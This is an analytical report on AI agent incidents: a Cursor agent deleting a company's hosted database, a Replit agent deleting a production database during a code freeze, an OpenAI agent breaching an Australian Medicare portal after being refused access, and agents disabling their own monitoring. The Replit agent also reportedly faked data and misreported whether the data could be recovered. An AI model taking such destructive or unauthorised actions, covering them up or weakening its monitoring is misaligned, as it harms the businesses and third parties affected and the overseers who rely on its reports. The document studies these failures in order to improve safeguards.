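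On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the data was back by Sunday. Railway had kept separate disaster backups and restored the database within 30 minutes of its chief executive's contact with Crane. Much less data was permanently lost than Crane's first account suggests, but the firms still lost a day to emergency work.

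Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but only on its website. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that when a person deletes a volume on the website, the company waits 48 hours and lets them undo it. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which carried out deletions immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, although it is not a review gate.

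Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, said that narrower tokens were available, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit which systems an agent can reach, while Crane also wanted to limit which operations it can perform. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway used its reply to promote its safety features.

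The agent's explanation also calls for caution, because a language model asked why it made a mistake can give a plausible reason that had no part in what it did. The explanation does quote a rule in the agent's instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a storage volume at a hosting company. A person would probably have seen that the same reasoning applied. Crane adds that the project had its own safety rules.

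### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, an agent deleted a live database despite a much clearer instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using an agent from the company Replit to build an app for browsing a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes nine days of work on the app, after which Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he had instructed it not to change any code without permission.

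The agent deleted the database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up the deletion by inventing reports and user data and by telling him that recovery was impossible.

Replit did recover the data, and The Stack points out that the company's introductory guide described a rollback that also reverses changes to the database. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's answer and started again from nothing, the loss could have become permanent. After an incident, people should therefore check for themselves what can be recovered, rather than rely on the agent that caused it.

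The agent had been told about the freeze. It may not have known about the rollback, but that affected only what happened after the deletion. The deletion was possible because the agent could change live data while still developing the app, and because no software enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

### The Medicare portal breach

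In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into another organisation's system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents presented to the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

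The agent made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, taken login details or deleted anything. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

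Nothing in these accounts suggests that a missing fact about Medicare caused the breach. Marles said that the agent sought unauthorised access after the system denied it information. Such a refusal is a sign that permission is missing, and even a person who knew nothing about Australian health care would normally respond by asking for access or reporting that the data was not public.

No limit at OpenAI stopped the agent from attacking an outside server, and nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon. A review this late is a poor safeguard, because a more harmful intrusion could have continued for weeks.

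### Missing knowledge and excessive permissions

These incidents can involve either or both of two kinds of failure. In a failure of knowledge, the agent lacked a fact that would have led it to act properly. In a failure of permission design, the system let the agent do something its task did not require.

| Incident | Relevant fact the agent may have lacked | Warning it already had | Technical limit that would have prevented the harm |
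|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The volume held production data | A rule against destructive commands | A token that worked only for web domains |
| Replit | None that explains the deletion | An instruction to freeze the code | No access to the live database |
| Medicare | None that explains the breach | A refusal of access | A block on attacks against outside servers |

PocketOS is the only case where missing knowledge is a convincing part of the explanation, since an agent that knew what the volume contained might have left it alone. But the next agent could be mistaken about something else, whereas a token restricted to web domains would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent believed. Crane also argues that instructions to a model are advice and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits. This agrees with *Unfinished-Bench*, where the agent had received the text of the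 rule in almost every violation.

The problem extends beyond coding agents with careless owners. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

Better permissions would still have left the agents with problems to solve. With a narrower token, the PocketOS agent would still have had a credential that did not match, and would have needed to ask somebody or find a safe solution. Setting good permissions also depends on people knowing their own systems. Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes, and wrote that PocketOS would never have stored it if he had. In that sense, both the agent and the people who decided what it could access lacked organisational context.

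### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Failures that are easy to notice get more publicity. Crane's post about a deleted database had over 6.8 million views within days. If an agent applies last year's discount to forty invoices, the press is unlikely to report it and the firm may never find out. In CoworkerBench, agents left required work undone more often than they overstepped, but unfinished work seldom makes the news. Published incidents therefore probably overstate the share of failures caused by excessive permissions.

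Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of tasks the agents attempted. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents deleted files, sometimes against explicit instructions, and sees a clear pattern. The list shows that the PocketOS deletion was not unique, but it cannot show whether Cursor's agents are less reliable than a competitor's, because a product used ten times as often would produce ten times as many such stories at the same reliability.

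Even when the number of runs is known, it may not give a useful rate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Most of those runs may never have encountered a server that refused them data, so dividing one breach by several billion could give a misleadingly low rate. The relevant figure is how often an agent breaks in after a refusal, and nobody has published it. The review may also have missed other breaches.

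Reports of a single incident can also get basic facts wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Replit recovered the data. ABC News, following the prime minister, dated the Medicare breach to 18 July, but documents later presented to parliament dated it to 19 June. Anyone who used these early reports to count permanent losses or measure delays would get the wrong answer.

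A good incident report can show that a particular sequence of events is possible. The PocketOS case showed in April 2026 that Railway's 48-hour delay did not apply to every deletion, as a manager at another Railway customer might have assumed it did. Other firms can check their own systems for the same weaknesses, such as a forgotten token with too much access or a backup stored beside the original, without knowing how often agents exploit them.
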